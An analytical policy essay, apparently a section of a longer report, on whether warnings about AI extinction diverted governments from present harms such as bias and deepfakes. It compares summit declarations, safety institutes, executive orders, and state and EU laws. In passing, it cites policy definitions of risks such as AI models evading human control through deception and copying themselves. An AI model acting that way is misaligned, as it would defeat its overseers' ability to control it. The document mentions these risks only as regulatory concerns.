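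The blogger who studied Google searches in 2023 counted three of the summit's four sessions on risk as related to existential risk. The official programme, also part of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), supports his count. Three of the roundtables covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered bias, elections, crime, online safety and global inequality. He left out four other roundtables, on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. None of these dealt only with catastrophe, so the full programme was less lopsided than his count suggests, though present harms still had only one session of their own.

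The chairs' conclusions appear in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The misuse group thought GPT-4 and similar models already made it slightly easier for unsophisticated people to carry out attacks, which is a present harm by most definitions. The loss-of-control group agreed that current models posed no existential risk, but could not rule it out for future ones. It suggested that governments might need to pause some frontier development.

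In the fourth roundtable, participants called the risks of existing models "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Whittaker had used "existential" in much the same way that spring. Bias was on the programme, but the word appears only once in the summaries of the eight roundtables, in a sentence about problems that AI might help to solve.

The Bletchley summit is good evidence that a government worried about catastrophe will devote most of a summit's agenda to it, but weaker evidence that work on present harms suffered as a result. Without the warnings there might have been no summit, since Sunak seems unlikely to have convened ministers from two dozen countries to discuss problems like biased hiring software. The summit may have taken officials' time away from present harms in the months around it, but nobody has measured that.

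### Whether the other forums acted

The organisers' written answer to their critics was that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought existing international processes and each country's own policies could best address them. They named the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. This answer would be weak if those forums had then done nothing.

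Other international forums also acted on AI. By May 2024 the OECD had updated its AI principles, and the United Nations General Assembly had adopted a resolution on trustworthy AI by consensus. World leaders welcomed both in texts collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and human rights in the same month. The Hiroshima process is a less convincing example because its code of conduct is for organisations that develop advanced AI, which makes it partly another forum for frontier models.

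The organisers of the Bletchley summit were right that other forums existed, but most of those forums produced principles, as the OECD had first done in 2019. They lacked means of examining the technology comparable to those of the new institute for catastrophic risk, which had staff, computing power and access to companies' models. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty scoring system can't ask the OECD to test it. In Britain she could complain to the data-protection or equality regulator, which already had legal powers that the institute lacked, but neither regulator got a laboratory as a result of the summit.

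### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments had held three more summits by early 2026. If talk of catastrophe at Bletchley had kept present harms off the agenda, those harms should have returned to it as the talk faded. The table compares the summits' main texts.

| Summit | Catastrophe and loss of control | Rights and bias | Jobs | Access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm and problems of control | Human rights, fairness, bias and privacy | Employment, as a field where AI is in use | Digital divide and help for developing countries |
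| Seoul, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Human rights and privacy, but not bias | Retraining | Part of "inclusivity", one of three themes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Only praise for the earlier summits' work on safety | Human rights, gender equality and consumer protection, but not bias or privacy | Observatories to study effects on work | First on the list of priorities |
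| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Skills and retraining | The main theme |

None of the texts mentions extinction. The strongest wording is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories also called human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important".

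At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries went further on catastrophic risk in some ways. They planned to work with companies to identify the point at which a model's dangers would become severe without safeguards. They also made innovation and inclusivity equal goals with safety. China didn't sign this time.

The Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) comes closest to what critics of Bletchley had asked for. Its 58 signatory countries promised to study AI's effects on jobs and to avoid market concentration, and they discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits. They still left out bias, and the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the reliability of information. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign (Business Standard, 2025).

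A year later, 90 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the declaration from the summit in New Delhi (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). It covers affordable access, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "harm" or "rights".

Of the four declarations, only Bletchley's contains the word "bias". Critics attacked that summit for ignoring discrimination, yet its declaration deals with the subject most directly, and discrimination and catastrophe both faded from the later texts. This counts against the idea that the two concerns simply compete. The comparison is imperfect because the hosts, the guests and the American government all changed between summits, and mentioning bias in a declaration commits governments to little. But if extinction had kept discrimination off the agenda, discrimination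 should have become more prominent than it did once extinction had disappeared by 2026.

Jobs and access did gain attention at the New Delhi summit. For a country with few computers and no leading AI company, being left out may be the most pressing harm. Before the summit, India's Press Information Bureau presented AI as a way to ensure "access, inclusion, and equity at scale". A critic who cares about global inequality could reasonably prefer the New Delhi summit to the one at Bletchley, even though the New Delhi declaration includes no protection for workers dismissed by an algorithm.

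### What moved the agenda

The hosts' priorities are part of the explanation. France wanted to attract investment and promote open models, and India wanted development. Some policymakers told Nolan (*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026) that the Paris summit had begun a shift from governance to commerce, and that the New Delhi summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. India's electronics minister expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years.

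The change of government in Washington also affected the summits. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology. A declaration acceptable to him could not promise much regulation of any kind. Britain declined to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. A government spokesperson said the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

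Companies made two voluntary, non-binding commitments in New Delhi, both concerning the present. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, which could help researchers study the effect on jobs, and to test their models better in languages that developers tend to neglect. The second commitment covers some of what Bletchley's signatories meant by bias, since a model that gives worse medical advice in Hindi than in English treats users unequally.

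Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, complained that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these had made it into the official outcome. His complaint covered a present harm as well as a catastrophic one, and commerce had displaced them both.

### The institutes

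Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. AI Safety Summit (2023), the event's official website, describes the British one as the first state-backed body focused on advanced AI safety "for the public interest". Its remit included present harms. Announcing the launch on 2 November 2023, the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme possibility of losing control of AI.

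On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

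The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2023 the Commerce Department gave the institute the job of developing standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and of helping researchers evaluate new risks and address "known impacts". In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to prioritize "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, along with the security of foreign AI systems. The department also asked it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

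| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name at foundation | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Present harms in the original remit | Bias and misinformation, by name | "Known impacts" and AI-generated content |
| Main subjects after the change | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and crime | Weapons, cyberattacks, foreign models and competitiveness |
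| Funding | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress (fiscal year 2024) |

Britain invested much more, based on budgets for 2024 and 2025, though later figures may differ. In April 2023, before the extinction statement, the government set aside an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Ministers wanted it to help Britain build and adopt such models and stay competitive. By that autumn the taskforce was working on frontier safety, and it then became the institute. The warnings probably did redirect this money, but it seems to have come from industrial policy rather than from work on discrimination.

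### Two explanations for the narrower remits

The timing suggests that extinction warnings did not push bias out of the institutes. If they had, it would probably have happened in 2023 or 2024, when the warnings were fresh and Sunak was repeating them. Bias was in the British remit at the height of the alarm, and a different government removed it 15 months later, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Work on extinction would also have been expected to gain from the change, but in the United States it did not. The phrase "demonstrable risks" excludes speculative catastrophes, and the administration took the word "safety" out of the institute's name. It had already dropped the term "AI safety" from its instructions to scientists who work with the institute.

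A turn to national security and competitiveness explains the American case much better. It accounts for the interest in foreign models, the hostility to foreign regulation and the continued work on weapons. It also explains why work on fairness was dropped, since the administration regarded much of it as political.

The British case is more mixed, because the institute kept its research on loss of control and runs the Alignment Project. Ministers justified the change by saying they wanted to concentrate on the most serious risks. Buolamwini objected to this kind of ranking in 2023, and years of extinction warnings may have made it seem natural to officials. But ministers also added fraud and child abuse, everyday crimes that don't threaten humanity's survival. They seem to have chosen harms according to whether the police and security services deal with them, and those services don't usually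 deal with biased software. The warnings may have made the decision easier to defend, but the new priorities fit a security agenda better than one focused on extinction.

Safety institutes could have done more about both extinction risk and present harms. At Seoul, leaders suggested that the institutes might monitor "AI harms and safety incidents" together and share what they learned. Britain already has the staff and computing power for such work, and a later government could broaden its institute's remit again.

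### One report on both kinds of risk

After the Bletchley summit, governments also commissioned a scientific assessment, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Ministers at Seoul welcomed an interim version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the assessment's second full edition, came out shortly before the New Delhi summit.

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud, sexual deepfakes and other criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, including people's reliance on AI companions. An official who opens the report to read about loss of control will find evidence on deepfakes in the same chapter. Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement and also leads the report, which shows that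 someone can take extinction seriously without ignoring people already harmed.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of the AI market. The 2026 edition dropped those sections because it narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities, but it still has one on loss of control. Of everything the summits produced, this change looks most like the crowding out of present harms, since a report has limited space and its editors had to choose what to cover.

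Extinction warnings didn't necessarily cause the cut, since the editors kept jobs, deepfakes and AI companions, which are all present concerns. They selected for what is new about the most capable models, and that criterion works against older problems such as biased face recognition, which harms people whether or not the software is at the frontier. The same criterion had shaped the scope of the Bletchley summit.

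Another body could now take up the missing subjects. At the Paris summit, governments reaffirmed their commitment to an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, and the UN General Assembly established both in August 2025. If the panel covers discrimination and privacy thoroughly, the division of labour that Britain proposed in 2023 will look better than it has so far.

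### September 2026

Catastrophic risk returned to the top of the diplomatic agenda within weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). Two days later, after Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange no later than November.

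The Security Council deals with threats to international peace, so the time it spent on AI probably replaced discussion of a war rather than of biased software. Trump and Xi would have been even less likely to spend their time on discrimination or surveillance. The critics of Bletchley could still object that two company executives got to describe the dangers to the Council, much as they objected to the 40 companies and industry bodies on Sunak's guest list.

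The incident channel may also be useful for events short of catastrophe. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the two governments would have needed a way to establish quickly that the July break-in wasn't an attack by the US government.

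## What laws cover

Laws and executive orders are a better guide than summit declarations to what a government was willing to act on, because they are harder to ignore. If extinction warnings diverted lawmakers, the laws they wrote after the spring of 2023 should deal mostly with catastrophe, or their measures on present harms should be weaker or later than they would otherwise have been.

### Biden's executive order

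President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety's statement and two days before the Bletchley summit. The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applies its strictest rules to "dual-use foundation models", large models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition's three examples of such threats are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

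Companies developing such a model had to tell the government how they were training and protecting it, who held its weights, and its results in safety tests, including tests of whether it could copy itself. Until officials set technical criteria, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Four sections of the order, on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, address present harms. Biden told the Labor Department to write guidance for federal contractors on discrimination by hiring software, and the housing department to do the same for software that screens tenants. The health department had to plan how states should use algorithms to award benefits, with checks for unjust denials and appeals to a human. The attorney general had to report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime prediction. Joy Buolamwini, who had worried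 that month about losing legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

Biden's executive order on AI covered present and future harms more evenly than it regulated them. It placed new duties mainly on firms that developed large models or owned large computing clusters, with rules for cloud providers to come later. For present harms, it mostly asked officials for reports, plans and guidance. It only "encouraged" two financial regulators to consider making lenders check their models for bias, and the communications regulator to consider action against AI robocalls.

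The order's binding rules on catastrophic risk and its advice on discrimination reflect the different powers a president has in each area, though a critic could see the contrast as support for the distraction hypothesis. For large models, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. No comparable statute covers biased hiring software, and a president can't create a new discrimination law by signing an order. But discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was already illegal, so guidance on how the existing laws apply to software was more useful than it might seem. Presidents have also traditionally not given orders to independent regulators, which is why the order only "encouraged" them to act. The extinction warnings may have persuaded Biden to use his powers over large models, but doing so took no powers away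 from civil rights officials.

Work on dangerous models could have taken staff time from work on present harms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write guidelines for testing dangerous models within 270 days and guidelines on a privacy technique within 365. But most of the other work on present harms fell to departments that had little to do with frontier models, such as Labor and Housing, so the two kinds of work competed for staff less than they would have in a single agency.

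Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), the order he used to do so, covered many of Biden's policies at once. In it, Trump complained about diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". Three days later, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". According to the Conference Board, a business research group, Trump's team had signalled the repeal during the transition over concerns that Biden's order stifled innovation.

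None of these reasons concerns extinction, and the revocation ended the whole order, including the reporting duties for dangerous models. By then the order had been in force for almost 15 months and most of its deadlines had passed. Agencies had therefore probably finished much of the guidance on present harms, but a new administration can withdraw guidance far more easily than it can repeal a law.

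### California in September 2024

Governor Gavin Newsom of California had to decide on both kinds of bill within a few weeks. On 17 September 2024 he signed three laws on deepfakes in elections (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content*, 2024). Two days later he signed three more, on sexually explicit deepfakes and the watermarking of AI content (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes*, 2024).

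ArentFox Schiff's *California Governor Signs 18 AI Bills Into Law* lists all 18 laws, including one that created criminal penalties for deepfake pornography and another that requires social media platforms to give victims a way to report it. NYU's *California's Legislative Push on AI* describes two that extended the state's child pornography laws to AI-generated images, and one confirming that the state's privacy law covers personal information inside AI systems.

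On 29 September Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. It was meant to stop people from using the largest models to cause "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to be able to switch off models under their control (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

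Swoboda and colleagues cite the veto of SB 1047 as evidence that politicians were not neglecting present harms. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was involved in critical decisions or used sensitive data, which is close to what AI ethics researchers would ask. He also contrasted the bill with "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Attention to present harms thus gave him an argument against regulating catastrophic ones, which is the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts.

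Newsom also wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI, and agreed with its author that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If the bill made legislators more interested in AI's dangers generally, it may have helped the deepfake laws pass. But governors tend to be polite about bills they veto, and legislators already had a strong reason to act on deepfakes in an election year.

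Federal judge John Mendez then struck down two election laws aimed at a present harm because they conflicted with the Constitution or existing federal law. He blocked AB 2839, a ban on distributing deceptive deepfakes around elections, within weeks of its signing, as Fortune (2024) reported. In August 2025 he struck it down because it violated the right to free speech, according to The Washington Times (2025). Earlier that month he had thrown out AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates, Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports. His reason was Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields platforms from liability for most of what users post, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

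### Laws for the largest models

Swoboda and colleagues considered whether legislators might impose burdens only on AI with certain future capabilities. They thought political leaders were not taking this approach, but two large states have since come close to it.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked order. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1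 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

These laws would not help someone who loses a job because of a biased algorithm. But passing SB 53 didn't stop California from legislating on present harms. Two weeks after signing it, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. Parents had been suing such companies for a year by then, and lawsuits again explain the timing better than anything said about superintelligence.

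That same day he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. He objected that the bill would burden businesses using even innocuous tools. Legislators revived the idea in 2026 and also considered two bills on independent checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. Independent auditors could be useful both to people worried about extinction and to people worried about present harms, although a licence to audit hiring software doesn't qualify someone to test how well a model answers questions about pathogens.

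Colorado went further on discrimination. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed a law requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators moved the date to June 2026, after businesses and Polis himself complained that it would be hard to comply with. MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* notes that Connecticut also came close to a broad AI law in 2024, until a veto threat stopped it.

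### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few politicians had heard of existential risk from AI. The original proposal dealt almost entirely with present harms. The Commission proposed banning a few practices and setting requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess people's credit or help the police identify suspects.

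The EU drafted its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, while the act was already moving through its institutions, and negotiators spent much of late 2023 arguing over them. Developers must document their models and respect copyright. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The act's introductory text lists examples of these risks, including weapons, loss of control, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy. ChatGPT would probably have led the EU to write some rules for such models even without the warnings of extinction. The warnings more likely influenced which risks are listed, and the list includes present harms too.

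The act applies in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025 and cover present harms such as social scoring and the mass scraping of faces from the internet. Duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Duties for high-risk systems were also due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

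The EU AI Act's rules on catastrophe went ahead, but its rules on discrimination were delayed. A European arrested because of a false face match, as Robert Williams was in Detroit, will have to wait until the end of 2027 for many of the protections the act promised. Of all the laws passed since 2023, this one looks most like what the critics predicted.

The Commission's stated reasons were practical. The European standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards it had requested to help companies comply. Many member states had not yet named the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission also presented the Omnibus as a way to cut costs for European businesses, which politicians had come to see as falling behind American and Chinese ones. It did not argue that it needed to concentrate on more serious dangers.

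The Commission's AI Office helped produce a code of practice for general-purpose models, which was finished in July 2025, but the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. If the same officials worked on both, the code may have delayed the guidance. The technical standards would have been late even without the code, because the bodies that write them draw mostly on experts from companies and national committees. The general-purpose rules were also easier to start on time because they apply to a handful of firms, most of which had agreed to follow the code.

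The Omnibus itself gives some reason to doubt that the EU lost interest in present harms. It added bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### Which present harms lost out

| Measure | Main target | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Both kinds of harm | Developers of the largest models report to the government; agencies write guidance and reports | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
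| Colorado's AI law, May 2024 | Discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and users | Legislators postponed its start in 2025, from February to June 2026 |
| California's sexual deepfake laws, September 2024 | Intimate and child abuse images | Criminal penalties; reporting tools on platforms | Newsom signed them |
| California's AB 2655 and AB 2839, September 2024 | Election deepfakes | Removal by platforms; a ban on distribution | A judge struck down both in August 2025 |
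| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophe | Safety plans, liability and the ability to shut models down | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Catastrophe | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Catastrophe | Published safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
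| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Both kinds of harm | Documentation; risk assessment for the most powerful models | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Discrimination and other harm to safety or rights | Risk management, good data and human oversight | The Omnibus postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Omnibus bans, 2026 | Intimate and child abuse images | A ban on systems that make them | Apply from 2 December 2026 |

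Lawmakers have acted against some present harms, and they moved quickly on sexual deepfakes. The US Congress, which has passed very little on AI, passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Protections against discrimination have fared much worse. They are what Colorado and Europe postponed, and they made up a large part of what Trump revoked.

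Extinction warnings may have distracted legislators from hiring software, but then it is unclear why they did not also distract them from deepfakes. The number of people who have to comply explains the difference better. A law on the largest models applies to a few rich companies, and a ban on sexual deepfakes applies mostly to people no politician wants to defend. A law on discrimination by AI applies to every bank, landlord, insurer and employer that uses the software, and they can all complain to their representatives. In the United States, discrimination had also become a partisan subject, as Trump's orders show.

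The warnings might still have an indirect effect. A legislator who voted for SB 53 can tell voters that she has dealt with AI, and may then feel less need to confront the employers. Nobody has shown that this happened. The Colorado and Connecticut cases are evidence against it, since neither state had a catastrophic-risk law when its discrimination bill ran into difficulty.

### What local officials wanted

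*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports a survey that covers the months when the warnings began. Elected officials in American counties, towns and townships answered the same questions in two waves. The first wave, of 524 officials, ran in April and May 2022. The second, of 504 different officials, ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, after the pause letter and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. The extinction statement came out about halfway through the second wave.

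The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Republicans moved most, from 43% to 68%, while Democrats went from 75% to 84%. The researchers found no significant change in support for any specific policy, or in what officials expected AI to do to their communities or the country. If the warnings had made officials think that ordinary harms didn't matter, support for measures against those harms should have fallen.

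This result gives some support to the view that the two concerns don't compete, but the survey could have missed a fairly large shift. To keep the questionnaire short, the researchers showed each official only 5 of 15 policies, so about 170 people in each wave rated any one policy. With samples that small, support that started near 50% would have to change by roughly 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons, which made the required change even larger. The survey could easily have missed a five-point fall in support for bias audits.

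The rise in general support for regulation isn't evidence of the warnings' effect either, because ChatGPT came out between the two waves and the researchers point to it as the likely cause. A better test may be to compare officials in their data who answered between 9 and 29 May 2023, and had not seen the extinction statement, with those who answered in June and might have. ChatGPT was available to both groups, so a difference between them would be better evidence of the warnings' effect than the comparison with 2022, as long as people who reply late to surveys aren't unusual in some other way.

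Across both waves, 80% of officials supported stricter data privacy rules, 76% supported retraining for workers at risk from automation, and 52% supported bias audits of hiring software. More officials opposed a ban on police use of face recognition than supported it. About half of the officials had no opinion on whether AI would increase bias and discrimination in their area or expected no change. Fighting discrimination therefore had less support among these officials than protecting privacy or helping workers, and the famous extinction warnings came too late to explain this in 2022. The study doesn't cover state or federal legislators, who write most of the relevant laws. More than half of the respondents said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

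### Counting bills

The same article cites other sources' counts of AI bills. Members of Congress proposed 88 in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, a rise of 440%, which implies about 35 the year before. Fourteen of the 191 became law. The subjects it lists include police use of AI, profiling of consumers and deepfakes in political advertising, but not catastrophic risk. Several states also set up groups to study the technology.

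Most state legislatures begin their sessions in January, so sponsors had probably written many of these bills before the pause letter appeared in late March. The 2023 figures are therefore better evidence of ChatGPT's effect than of the warnings' effect. Congress offers a slightly better test because its members introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy technology, election interference and deepfakes between June and November 2023, after the extinction statement. None became law that year, but the sponsors were still thinking about present harms.

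By early October 2024, MultiState was tracking 694 AI bills in 45 states, of which 90 (13%) had become law. The share in 2023 was 7%, but the two figures come from different trackers, which may use different definitions of an AI bill. MultiState also reports that Governor Newsom of California signed 18 AI laws, but the two numbers it adds to reach that total, 13 and 7, make 20.

None of these totals shows, year by year, how many bills address catastrophe and how many address discrimination, fraud or deepfakes. Counting them would be tedious but not difficult, since the text of every bill is public. A researcher would have to decide how to classify bills that cover both kinds of harm and bills that only set up a committee.

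### What a count of laws can't show

Even a perfect count of laws would not show whether companies obey them. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, one of the first laws against biased hiring software. It requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of such tools and publish the results, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators look for the results on the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audits. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide that it doesn't apply to them, so the other 373 were not necessarily breaking it, but an applicant can't tell which ones were.

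Counts of new laws also miss protections that already existed. An American employer who rejects applicants because they are women violates the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even if a program recommended the rejections, and a legislature that passes nothing new may think the old law is enough. No old law dealt with models that help people make pathogens. A count of new laws will therefore make lawmakers look more interested in novel dangers than they are. It will also miss the weakening of the old protections, because an agency can stop investigating complaints without any change to the statute.

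Looking at what laws cover also misses competition for legislative time. The best candidate for such crowding out is California in 2024. AB 2930 would have required tests for discrimination in software that makes important decisions about people. Its author narrowed it to employment, then dropped it on 31 August, the last day of the session. SB 1047 had cleared the legislature that same week after months of national publicity. Staff, committee hours and goodwill that went to SB 1047 could have gone to AB 2930.

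But an earlier version of the discrimination bill had already failed in May 2023, nine months before SB 1047 was introduced. As in Colorado, the bill would have applied to many businesses that didn't want it. To find out whether SB 1047 caused the later version to fail, someone would have to ask the senators and staff who handled both bills, or compare the hours that committees spent on each.

Bills that were never written are harder still to trace. A legislator's aide with time for one AI bill might draft one on frontier models because newspapers are discussing them, leaving no record of the bill on automated welfare decisions that she would otherwise have drafted. The warnings could also have had the opposite effect, if the extinction statement first interested an aide in AI and she then wrote a bill about tenant screening. Advocacy groups keep the model bills they offer to legislators,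 and their files would show which ones legislators sponsored before the spring of 2023 but not afterwards.

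## Regulatory capture, national rivalry and political backlash

Critics have blamed extinction warnings for several ways a legislature might abandon a bill on present harms, such as one on hiring software, even when it has time to pass it. Companies might persuade it to pass rules that suit them instead. Its members might decide that any rule would help China, or they might tire of alarming claims about AI and ignore the next person who complains, whatever the complaint. In each case people would lose protection from present harms even if the public worried about those harms as much as before, so surveys and counts of headlines would not show the loss.

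### Rules that suit the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Suppose a licence to train a large model costs $10 million in legal fees and testing. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a start-up with $15 million would have to spend two-thirds of its money. Few people want amateurs handling something that could kill everybody, so warnings of extinction make a good argument for such a licence.

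A company can also benefit from regulation that doesn't keep competitors out. If officials depend on its experts to explain the technology, they may regulate the dangers those experts find interesting. This influence matters more for present harms than barriers to competition do, because a regulator who has learned about AI from people who build large models may never think about face recognition.

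The suspicion of regulatory capture took hold on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. He also said he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source developers. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. The following month *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied the European Union to keep general-purpose models such as its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. The lobbying is better evidence for the critics than the licensing proposal, because it shows the company resisting rules on a product it was already selling while publicly asking for rules on powerful future systems.

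Licensing might even have helped with some present harms. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a bill that would have required licences both for models like GPT-4 and for AI in high-risk uses such as face recognition. Under such a law, the software behind Robert Williams's arrest might have needed a licence. Congress never passed the plan, so there was no licensing agency for OpenAI to capture, and by May 2025 Altman opposed the idea. He told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

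A law professor who specialises in AI made the capture argument in Flux soon after the extinction statement. The professor thought most signatories were sincere, but expected the industry to prefer a distant danger because dealing with it costs less than fixing products that already make errors and discriminate. The professor predicted that action on extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. That forecast seems only partly right. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put legal duties on the largest developers, though a sceptic could call the safety plans they require white papers.

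Kayser-Bril thinks the strategy worked in Europe. He notes that the European Commission's 2021 papers on AI risk did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he says, she was pushing to water down the AI Act. But the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted hardest that autumn. They wanted the makers of large general models to regulate themselves. They were protecting European start-ups such as Mistral, and they objected to the rules that came to cover catastrophic risk.

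Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 specialists for a 2024 study of regulatory capture, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen said the industry gains influence through agenda-setting, the most commonly named method. The specialists worried mainly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasise some goals. The distraction hypothesis predicts such overemphasis, but the interviews show only what the specialists believe.

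### Staff paid for by donors

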